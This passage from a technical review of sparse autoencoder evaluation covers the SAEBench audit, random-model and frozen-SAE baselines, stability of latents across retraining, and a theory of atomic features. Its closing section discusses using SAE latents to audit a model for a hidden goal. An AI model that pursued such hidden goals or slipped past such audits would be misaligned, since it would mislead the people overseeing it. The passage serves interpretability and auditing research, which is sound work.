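Only seven of the 34 scores passed 0.20, where each setting of a test, such as SCR with ten deletions, counts as a separate score. They were:

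- mean squared error, explained variance, and the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions
- the share of latents that are not dead
- probing on 113 datasets with one latent and with five
- RAVEL.

The first three measure almost the same thing, so there are fewer than seven independent ways to tell these SAEs apart. The best SAE also depends on the measure. In every training run, reconstruction was best with one smaller dictionary per step, while five-latent probing was best with two smaller dictionaries.

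For nine of the 34 scores, including SCR and TPP with ten deletions, a different version won in each of the three training runs. If winners were random, this would happen for about 13 scores, so Chanin offers the result only as an illustration. It shows how easily someone who trains each version once could pick a winner by luck.

The scores agreed much better when the SAEs were very different. The average rank correlation between scores was 0.44 among the two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, but 0.08 among the four similar Matryoshka SAEs.

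### Limits of the audit

Chanin couldn't compare automated interpretation or RAVEL with known features because the synthetic activations come with no text for a judge to read and no language model whose answers an edit could change. RAVEL gives stable results when repeated and can distinguish similar SAEs, but it could still be measuring something other than what it is meant to measure.

Most of the analysis used one language model, Gemma-2-2B. Chanin repeated the noise measurements on SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B and found a similar pattern, though without RAVEL, which SAEBench supports only for Gemma. The tests during training and the comparison of similar SAEs used only Gemma. The four SAEs with the longest training had one run each, and separating the sources of variance requires at least three runs per version.

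The audit also omitted two of SAEBench's tests, unlearning because it needs chat models and absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure. Chanin was one of the two people who implemented the absorption test for SAEBench, so it would be useful for someone else to check that test.

This affects the case for Matryoshka SAEs, which relied partly on SCR and TPP. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that they still score better on absorption and RAVEL, and recommends keeping the individual scores with their uncertainty instead of trusting the overall ranking. Some papers continue to report SCR and TPP, including *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), which uses SAEBench to study how removing weights from a language model affects its SAEs.

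## Comparison with randomized autoencoders and models

An SAE's score means little unless we know what an SAE would score without learning anything. In a null test, the researcher removes the learning, recomputes the score, and compares the two. If an SAE scores 0.90 and a version that learned almost nothing scores 0.88, the 0.90 is no evidence that the SAE found the model's features.

This result would be evidence against the score rather than the SAE. When a randomized baseline scores almost as high, the SAE may still have learned real features, but its score isn't evidence that it did. A large gap doesn't prove success either. The chess latents for check scored 1.00, compared with 0.00 on a random network, but turned out to depend on a plus sign in the transcript.

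To test whether an SAE's score depends on anything the language model learned, a researcher can randomize the language model and train an ordinary SAE on it. She can also keep the trained language model and hold part of the SAE at random values to test whether the score depends on what the SAE learned.

### SAEs on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, randomized the language model. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained TopK SAEs on five versions of each:

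- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before training, from weights that Pythia's developers published
- a model in which every weight is random, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in that matrix
- the same, except that it keeps the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input
- a control, which has the trained weights but receives a new random vector each time a token occurs, so that "dog" never looks the same twice.

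The control receives no usable information about the text, so its latents should be impossible to label. In the other random models, a token always has the same vector, even if that vector is untrained.

For each SAE, Heap and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 latents and then scored the labels by fuzzing, in which a judge checks marked tokens. They report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the judge rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5.

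The random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the control. They also resembled the trained model on explained variance. The pattern held when the researchers changed the number of latents and the L0, and when they trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text. Loss recovered can't be compared, because a random model predicts text very poorly with or without the SAE.

The interpretation score also failed to detect a bad SAE. On the trained Pythia-1B, an SAE with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time was clearly worse on explained variance and loss recovered than one with 64 per dimension and 32 active, but their interpretation scores were similar.

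### Single tokens

Heap and colleagues suspected that the latents of the random models were simpler, so they measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is token t's share of the latent's total activation in its strongest examples, the spread is the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ.

Entropy is zero for a latent that fires on only one token. It rose from the early layers to the late ones in the trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in the random models.

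Two latents from layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B show that latents with very different entropies can get nearly the same interpretation score. One, from a random model, fired on the word "record" and had an entropy of 0.001 and a score of 0.97. The other, from the trained model, fired on numbers in European street addresses and had an entropy of 0.414 and a score of 0.96.

Even a wrong label can score highly. Another latent from a random model fired on the word "hand". Its label described body parts and objects held in the hand, although three of the five examples shown were the phrase "on the other hand". The label scored 0.92, presumably because a judge who reads it will still pick out the word "hand".

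Heap and colleagues publish scores for two randomly chosen latents per layer of Pythia-6.9B. Splitting those from layers 0 to 16 by entropy gives these averages:

| Language model | Entropy of 0.12 or less | Entropy above 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.94 (5 latents) | 0.89 (5 latents) |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.92 (6 latents) | 0.69 (4 latents) |

Twenty latents are too few to prove anything, but the larger sample that Heap and colleagues plotted has the same pattern. In the random models, latents that fired on more varied tokens tended to have worse labels. Only the trained model had latents that fired on varied tokens and still matched their labels well. This difference doesn't show in the average score because single-token latents are easy to label.

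Researchers made much the same point about the first version of the paper in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter noted that all the latents sampled from random models in the paper's appendix were single-token latents. Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's work on GPT-4, blamed the evaluation methods and expected SAEs on random networks to be much worse. Commenters also recalled that Bricken and colleagues had trained an SAE on their one-layer model with random weights in 2023. Many of its latents were single-token, and the rest fired on seemingly arbitrary pieces of LaTeX or code that the team couldn't interpret.

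Heap and colleagues narrowed their own claim too. In the first version of their paper, they suggested that SAEs give limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the revised version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they say that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones, but that average interpretation scores don't show whether they do.

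### Where the structure comes from

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why a random network has structure for an SAE to find, and they leave open which matters more.

One is that the structure is already in the text and random weights preserve it. Suppose that the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz. After multiplication by a random matrix W, it becomes

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the strengths in z are the same, including which ones are zero. An SAE could therefore find the same pattern of firing as before. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions like ReLU, so the argument is exact only for the linear part.

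The other explanation is that random networks create sparse structure. Heap and colleagues passed Gaussian noise and data built from sparse features through a small random network, then trained SAEs on the outputs. The SAEs described the output for noise almost as sparsely as the output for the sparse data, even though the two inputs were very different. If this also happens in large models, an SAE could reconstruct activations well at a low L0 partly because of the network's architecture.

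### Three ways to freeze an SAE

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized the SAE. Besides the synthetic experiments described earlier, they trained SAEs on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, with 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. They compared each fully trained SAE with three baselines:

- In the *frozen decoder* baseline, every decoder direction keeps its random starting value. The encoder trains normally, so the SAE can still learn when each latent should fire.
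- In the *frozen encoder* baseline, the encoder's directions keep their random starting values. Each latent therefore measures the activation along a random direction, and training can adjust only the threshold for firing and the decoder.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder* baseline, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder trains normally.

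These are the results for JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.62 |

Even the frozen decoder in this table contains some information about real activations. Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as those activations, so the directions were more likely to point where activations vary most. When they drew the directions uniformly, explained variance fell to 0.46.

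For the interpretation score, GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 latents per SAE and used each label to classify 50 passages that activated the latent and 50 that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. With BatchTopK SAEs, the fully trained version averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Some high-scoring latents had labels such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

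### The claim that the baselines match

Korznikov and colleagues summarize their BatchTopK results as showing that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretation (0.87 against 0.90), one-latent probing (0.69 against 0.72) and RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). These figures come from more than one baseline. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing but only 0.55 on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 on probing and 0.73 on RAVEL.

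Their significance tests also show more difference than "match" suggests. For each metric, they compared the fully trained SAE with five frozen versions across the three layers and two SAE designs, making 30 comparisons (they tried two ways of drawing the random directions for the fully frozen baselines). The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, in 21 for one-latent probing and in 20 for RAVEL. They had only three runs per version, so a gap that isn't significant may still be real.

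For RAVEL, the result depends almost entirely on the kind of freezing. The fully trained SAE significantly beat fully frozen SAEs in 20 of 24 comparisons, but it did not significantly beat soft-frozen SAEs in any of six.

RAVEL is also nearly useless as a null test in two of the three layers. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, and the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 on Llama. The baselines scored about 0.49 to 0.52 on those two layers, but they had little room to score much lower than the trained SAEs. Layer 12 is a better test because the trained SAEs reached 0.72 there, and the fully frozen SAEs did clearly worse.

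### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

The soft-frozen decoder gives the strongest baseline results, so it matters how random that decoder is. A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the starting point still leaves the decoder a lot of room to change.

Let r be a latent's random starting direction and t the direction of a feature at right angles to it, both of length one. The latent can move to

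w = 0.8r + 0.6t.

Its length is √(0.64 + 0.36) = 1. Its similarity to the start is 0.8, which the constraint allows, and its similarity to the feature is 0.6. A random direction in n dimensions typically has a similarity of about 1/√n to a feature, which is 1/48, or about 0.02, in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. A soft-frozen latent can therefore reach a similarity about 29 times that of a typical random direction, and each of the 73,728 latents can do this for a different feature.

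The share of a feature's squared length that one latent can reproduce is the square of their similarity. At 0.6 this is 36%, and at 0.02 it is 0.04%. Several latents can do better together because their random parts partly cancel. If four latents with unrelated starting points all move towards t and fire equally, their sum is 2.4t plus a random part of length about 0.8 × √4 = 1.6. The similarity of the sum to the feature is

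2.4 / √(2.4² + 1.6²) ≈ 0.83.

Korznikov and colleagues reach a very different conclusion. They calculate that an arbitrary feature has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the permitted range of any latent, and infer that a soft-frozen SAE is very unlikely to align with features beyond chance. The bound is correct for an exact match, but it doesn't rule out a similarity of 0.6, which a latent can reach with any feature at right angles to its initial direction.

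Their test of stricter limits is informative here. The table shows their BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma, with uniformly drawn starting directions. The second column extends the calculation above, using √(1 − τ²) for a minimum similarity of τ:

| Minimum similarity to the start | Highest similarity to a feature at right angles | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
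| No limit (fully trained) | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1.00 (frozen decoder) | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Explained variance and RAVEL both fall sharply once the directions can't move at all, although Korznikov and colleagues emphasize how little probing and RAVEL change between 0.80 and 0.95. The SAE seems to get much of its performance from the movement that the constraint allows, so "constrained" describes the soft-frozen baseline better than "random". One-latent probing, however, doesn't get worse when the directions stop moving, and its low sensitivity is a problem for that score.

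None of this proves that soft-frozen latents move towards the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues favour another explanation, lazy training, in which a network improves through tiny changes to its random starting weights. In one ordinary JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most decoder directions were still close to where they had started. But a cosine similarity of 0.8 means a turn of 37 degrees, which isn't tiny when two random directions are about 90 degrees apart. Since the fully trained and soft-frozen SAEs began with identical weights, comparing how their directions moved would help distinguish these explanations.

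### What each baseline can test

A baseline that freezes part of an SAE is a fair null test only for scores that depend on the frozen part. Chanin's audit shuffled decoder directions and showed that interpretation and probing scores depend only on when latents fire. The encoder can still learn when latents should fire if the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen, so an SAE of either kind that does well on these scores may have learned a great deal.

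The frozen encoder is the better test for interpretation and probing, and it did worse on both, but it still had some success. A frozen latent fires on the texts furthest along a random direction, and annotators in the BERT experiment described earlier found patterns in most sets of texts chosen that way. Korznikov and colleagues add that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. This could explain why random encoders reached 0.64 with a single latent, where guessing gives 0.50.

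With the five-latent probes, the best baseline was still only 3–8% behind. Korznikov and colleagues use this result to answer the possible objection that testing latents one at a time is unfair to SAEs because latents represent concepts in groups. They also point out that researchers usually label and edit latents one at a time, so a dictionary that worked only in groups would undermine those uses.

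They present this as a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train all three baselines on the same data, repeat the runs where possible, and compare the design with the baselines separately on each score. By that standard, explained variance and RAVEL on layer 12 can distinguish a fully trained SAE from one with a fully frozen decoder or encoder, but one-latent probing often can't.

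## Whether retraining finds the same features

If a language model has one true set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained separately on the same activations should learn the same latents. A researcher can test this by training the SAE again from different random weights and comparing the latents, which doesn't require knowing any of the features.

### Two random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the output of one component of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and received the same eight billion tokens in the same order. The SAEs differed only in the random seed, the number that determines their starting weights.

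The latents of an SAE have no natural order, so the researchers first paired them up using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

A similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so two shared latents can differ noticeably. But a match this close is very unlikely to occur by chance, because among 32,768 random directions in the 768 dimensions of these activations, the nearest to any given direction typically has a similarity of only about 0.15.

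Only 42% of the latents in the Pythia SAEs were shared across seeds, compared with 30% for SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Most latents in the Pythia SAEs had either a close partner or a poor one, so near misses at the cutoff don't explain the low share. Adding seeds gave more latents a counterpart, but slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in each still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

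Interpreting a latent doesn't show whether retraining will find it again. Latents that appeared in more of the SAEs had better automated interpretation scores on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. For example, one latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 to it and fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

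The overlap also depended on how Paulo and Belrose trained the SAEs. It fell when they added latents or let more of them fire at once, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated SAEs overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Consistent with this, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that 94% of latents had a match when they compared ReLU SAEs of equal size on GPT-2. They compared only decoder directions and let several latents match the same one, but Paulo and Belrose found that a looser rule of this kind hardly changed their figure. The gap between the two studies is more likely due to the design and smaller size of the SAEs that Leask, Bussmann and colleagues used.

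Two SAEs can also learn similar latents because they started with identical weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection used the same random seed, so this may partly explain similarities between latents in those SAEs.

### An average similarity of 0.80

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs can be much more consistent than this. They calculated the MCC between two trained SAEs, instead of between an SAE and a set of true directions. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, scored about 0.80, close to Nelson and colleagues' figure of 0.813 for a standard TopK SAE on the same model.

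The 0.80 is an average similarity, not the share of latents that match. The same average would result if every pair had a similarity of 0.80, or if four fifths of the pairs were identical and the rest were at right angles. The actual distribution was closer to this second case, with about 83% of pairs above 0.58 and 8% below 0.34.

These SAEs agreed more than those of Paulo and Belrose, but under favourable conditions. They had half as many latents, they were trained on a different part of the model, and for each design Song and colleagues picked the training settings that gave the highest agreement across three runs. The 0.80 is a good estimate of what a researcher can reach by aiming for consistency, but a weaker guide to how well already published SAEs would agree.

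The two studies also rank the designs differently. Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent of seven designs, whereas Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than ReLU. Song and colleagues attribute the 30% overlap to standard ReLU SAEs, but it came from TopK SAEs, so the two studies disagree more than Song and colleagues suggest. Many latents in Song and colleagues' ReLU SAEs almost never fired, which lowered the average consistency and may explain the disagreement.

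Rare latents were generally less consistent. In the TopK SAEs, the average similarity was 0.51 for latents that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for the most common ones. Song and colleagues also had a language model label both latents in a pair and rate from 1 to 10 how similar the labels were. Pairs whose directions had a similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7, so latents with similar directions tend to have similar meanings.

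### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

When a latent fails to reappear, the new SAE may have missed that part of the activations, or it may represent the same part with different directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues tried to find out which in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. The latent's reappearance rate is the fraction of those SAEs with a match, so a latent matched in 76 of them has a rate of 0.8.

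The average rate was about 0.75, but few latents were near the average. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if its rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and they mattered less to the reconstruction. To allow for the difference in frequency, the researchers deleted four unstable latents for every stable one. Deleting the stable latents still did far more damage to explained variance and to the language model's predictions. The labels also differed. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 correctly identified a latent's group 88% of the time from the label alone.

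Although the unstable latents did not match one by one, together they covered much the same subspace in every run. An invented example in three dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose one SAE learns the directions

(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another learns

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3.

Each set consists of three directions at right angles to each other and spans the whole space. But the highest similarity between any direction in the first set and any in the second is 2/3, or about 0.67, so under the 0.7 rule the two SAEs share no features.

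If this is what happens in GPT-2, the unstable latents do describe something real in the activations, but their directions are arbitrary. We would expect this of features with several dimensions, like the circle of weekdays, which has no preferred axes. However, the unstable directions had an effective dimension of about 60–65% of the full space, compared with 80% for the stable ones, and two random subspaces the size of the unstable one would also overlap a good deal. Better evidence comes from a classifier that Gerasimov and colleagues trained to recognise unstable latents by their directions in one SAE. It worked almost as well on an SAE from another seed, so the unstable directions do lie in a recognisable region.

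Gerasimov and colleagues also used retraining to choose the starting latents for a new SAE. They pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on SAEBench. But when they trained such SAEs for longer, some latents drifted back to less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

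### More training data

Researchers can also vary how much data an SAE receives. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE | Tokens | Same partner in both pairings | Shared (both similarities above 0.7) |
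|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

The BatchTopK SAEs trained on 5 million tokens recovered almost as much of the loss as the reference SAEs, with an average difference of 0.007. But 98% of their latents still lacked a close match in the reference, so it would be wrong to conclude from that score alone that they had finished learning. The other SAEBench scores did not show the difference either. They changed more than reconstruction did, but in no consistent direction, and some were better with less data.

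The cutoff affects these figures a great deal. For a BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B with 50 million tokens, the share of matching latents was 18% at a cutoff of 0.7, 49% at 0.5 and 73% at 0.3. A lower cutoff isn't obviously more accurate, though. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one latent fired on medical words, particularly about cancer, and the other on mathematical expressions and code.

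Even the 29% may overestimate what independent runs would share. In two of the study's three example pairs, the matching latents have the same index in both SAEs (2782 in one pair, 1507 in the other). Since the order of latents is arbitrary, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights.

The study also proves that SAEs trained on enough data will converge on the same latents, but the proof assumes that only one dictionary minimises the loss. If several dictionaries fit equally well, retraining could still produce different latents, because more data can only remove differences due to sampling.

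### Stitching SAEs of different sizes

Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes to see whether any of them finds a canonical set of features. They call a set canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and used two more from Gemma Scope.

Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the effect on reconstruction. Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and the small SAE reconstructs it as (2, 0), a squared error of 1. Adding a latent that contributes (0, 1) reduces the error to zero, so the latent must carry information that the small SAE lacked. They call this a novel latent. Adding a latent that contributes (2, 0) changes the reconstruction to (4, 0) and raises the error to 5, because the latent repeats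 what the small SAE already has. This is a reconstruction latent, and it can only replace existing latents.

Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified latents by their directions. On GPT-2, they called a latent in the larger SAE novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, since adding such latents usually reduced the smaller SAE's error. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were novel compared with the SAE half its size. One fired on "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and its latents weren't just broader versions of those in the larger one.

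Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which differs from ordinary feature splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A large SAE could have a latent for each of the nine combinations and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combination latents, although the model represents only six features.

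To see whether real latents are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-SAE's latents also resembled those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

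Leask and colleagues conclude that no size of SAE gives a canonical set of features, because small SAEs miss some features and large ones contain features that are combinations of others. They advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

The evidence that small SAEs are incomplete is strong, but it doesn't count against the existence of true features, because a larger SAE could still find the rest. The argument against true features therefore depends on the evidence that latents are combinations of simpler pieces. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so a large part of a typical latent isn't made of these pieces. A language model could also have a separate feature for Einstein whose direction lies near those for Germany and science, because the model treats related things in similar ways. A meta-SAE would break that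 direction down too. Leask and colleagues don't claim to have shown that canonical features don't exist, and they note that they studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that we should expect much of this variation if true features exist. They start from one postulate, a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis. It says that every representation in the model is exactly a sum, with positive strengths, of at most K directions from a fixed list of M. The directions must also be different enough that no combination of up to 2K of them nearly cancels out. Peng and colleagues call the directions on this list atomic features.

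Their first theorem concerns uniqueness. Suppose that every combination of K features occurs, at sufficiently varied strengths. Then any other dictionary that meets the same condition on cancelling and describes every representation exactly is less efficient. A dictionary that meets these two requirements can't use fewer than K directions per input. If it has fewer than M directions in total, it must use at least 2K of them on some input. If it matches both M and K, it is the same as the original dictionary. The classical results covered only this last case.

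The theorem rules out the nine colour-and-shape latents when strengths vary, because a finite set of fixed directions, used one at a time, cannot reproduce every mix of blue and square.

Real SAEs have too few latents and reconstruct only approximately, so Peng and colleagues prove a second theorem, which they call the recovery principle. It applies to an SAE with m latents that may use K at a time and whose error is reasonably close to the lowest possible. If any two features sometimes occur apart, such an SAE has a latent for each feature whose frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of all the features beyond the m most common. A larger SAE leaves fewer features out, so it should recover more features, roughly from the most common down.

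The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as 1/i², the number of features the guarantee covers grows only as the square root of the number of latents, so covering twice as many features takes four times as many latents. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs in simulations recovered many more features than the guarantee covers.

A third theorem extends the principle to features like "animal" and "dog", where one requires the other. It promises latents that fire at the right times but not ones with the right directions. Let u and v be the directions of "animal" and "dog", with strengths a and d. For any positive λ,

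(a + λd)u + d(v − λu) = au + dv.

So the data don't determine whether a "dog" latent lies along v or v − λu, though either would fire on exactly the dogs. The theorem requires strengths to vary, and they did not in the earlier example of animals and dogs. It also requires that the SAE be allowed to use enough latents at once to represent both parent and child.

### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues tested three predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mainly for tasks such as search. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents.

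The first prediction is that common features persist as SAEs grow. About 70% of the decoder directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every one of the five larger sizes, again at a similarity of 0.7. When Peng and colleagues instead matched latents by when they fired, the figures were 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

The second is that SAEs trained on different texts share the features common in both. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five sets of texts. One set contained only datasets built from Wikipedia, and another contained only the remaining datasets. Any two SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their latents, though some of the sets overlapped, which probably raised the higher figures. For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched between any two sets, and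 usually almost none did, so similarity between the texts alone doesn't explain the result.

The third prediction is that a broad latent lost to feature splitting will return in a large enough SAE. In the smallest SAE for the Google model, the best latent for the initial letter "a" fired on 96% of inputs beginning with "ab". This fell to 24% with 2,048 latents and was back at 95% with 131,072. But the larger SAEs were also allowed to use more latents at once (a higher L0). When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use just as many, the dip disappeared. They suggest that too low an L0 may be the main cause of splitting, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results on synthetic data.

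Peng and colleagues agree with Leask and colleagues that SAEs learn combinations, but the two groups disagree about what happens as SAEs grow. Leask and colleagues expect more combinations. Peng and colleagues, who call the combinations molecules, expect them to separate into atoms if L0 is high enough. Leask and colleagues increased the size of their GPT-2 SAEs more than a hundredfold, but L0 stayed between 35 and 44. If more than about 40 features are typically active in that layer, both groups would expect combinations. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with a higher L0 to test which group is right.

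The 70% and the 30% can't be compared directly either. Peng and colleagues looked for a small SAE's latents in larger SAEs, which have more latents that could match, and they compared only decoder directions. More importantly, an embedding model produces one vector per text, whereas most SAEs for language models are trained on a separate activation for each token. Peng and colleagues call token activations the natural next test. They also used their largest SAE's latents as stand-ins for atoms when they broke the latents of smaller SAEs into molecules. This illustrates the theory but can't confirm it, because the largest SAE's latents may also be combinations.

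### Agreement without truth

Agreement between runs isn't enough to show that a method has found a language model's features. The simplest example is PCA, which gives the same directions every time it is run on the same data, apart from their signs. It would get a perfect score for consistency across seeds, but few researchers would consider those directions the model's features.

Song and colleagues argue that agreement is still a good substitute for ground truth, because in their synthetic experiments it rose and fell with the MCC against the true directions and was a lower bound on it. With 80 latents for 800 features, agreement was 0.60 and the true MCC was 0.75. With 160 latents for 80 features, agreement was 0.77 and the true MCC was 0.95. In the second case, the SAEs had found nearly all the features, but their spare latents could differ between runs, so low agreement doesn't prove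 that SAEs have failed to find the true features.

The lower bound doesn't hold in general. In the earlier example of animals and dogs, every run could learn dictionary B, whose latents point along u and (u + v)/√2, and the agreement between runs would be 1. But the MCC with the true directions u and v would be (1 + 0.71)/2, or about 0.85. Song and colleagues generated their data by choosing features at random, in some cases from within a cluster, so no feature required another to be present.

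Other errors can also repeat across runs. Independent SAEs could all merge two features that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, notes that this can happen with any method based on reconstruction alone. An L0 that is too low can also push every run towards similar mixtures of correlated features. Retraining might expose some mistakes in L0, since Song and colleagues found that agreement between runs fell when they set K too high or too low. But their data did not have such correlations.

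Agreement is better evidence when the runs have less in common. If a latent reappears with a new seed, it isn't an accident of the starting weights. If it also reappears when the texts change, it is less likely to reflect the peculiarities of one dataset. PCA mostly fails this second test. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends that researchers report stability across seeds, test latents by intervening on them, and describe the result as one valid approximate decomposition, not as the true features. Interventions are needed because changing the seed, size or texts doesn't change the training objective, so a wrong dictionary that lowers the loss can reappear after all three changes.

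## Using sparse autoencoders to diagnose a model

Diagnosing a model with an SAE means using the SAE's latents to conclude that the model has or lacks some property, such as a hidden goal or a reliance on misleading cues. An auditor may want a lead to follow up, confirmation of a suspicion, or grounds for ruling it out. Mistakenly ruling out a problem could lead people to deploy an unsafe model, whereas a false lead only wastes some of the auditor's time.

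Ruling a property out is usually harder than finding a lead. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden goal. She has a latent whose label describes this goal, and it would fire during her tests in 40% of models that have the goal and 1% of models that don't. If it fires, the probability that the model has the goal rises to

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 82%.

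If it stays silent, the probability falls only to

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.99) ≈ 6%.

A latent can be inactive even when the property is present. The SAE may have no latent for that property, or a more specific latent may have absorbed the case. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against treating an inactive latent as a sign that the information is absent. Researchers have tested latents on properties with known answers to find out how well they detect them in practice.

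### SAE probes against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probes that use only a few latents on 113 datasets. Each dataset is a yes-or-no task, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They reasoned that if latents match the concepts a model uses, these probes should have an advantage when training data are scarce or messy, because they have fewer irrelevant patterns to learn.

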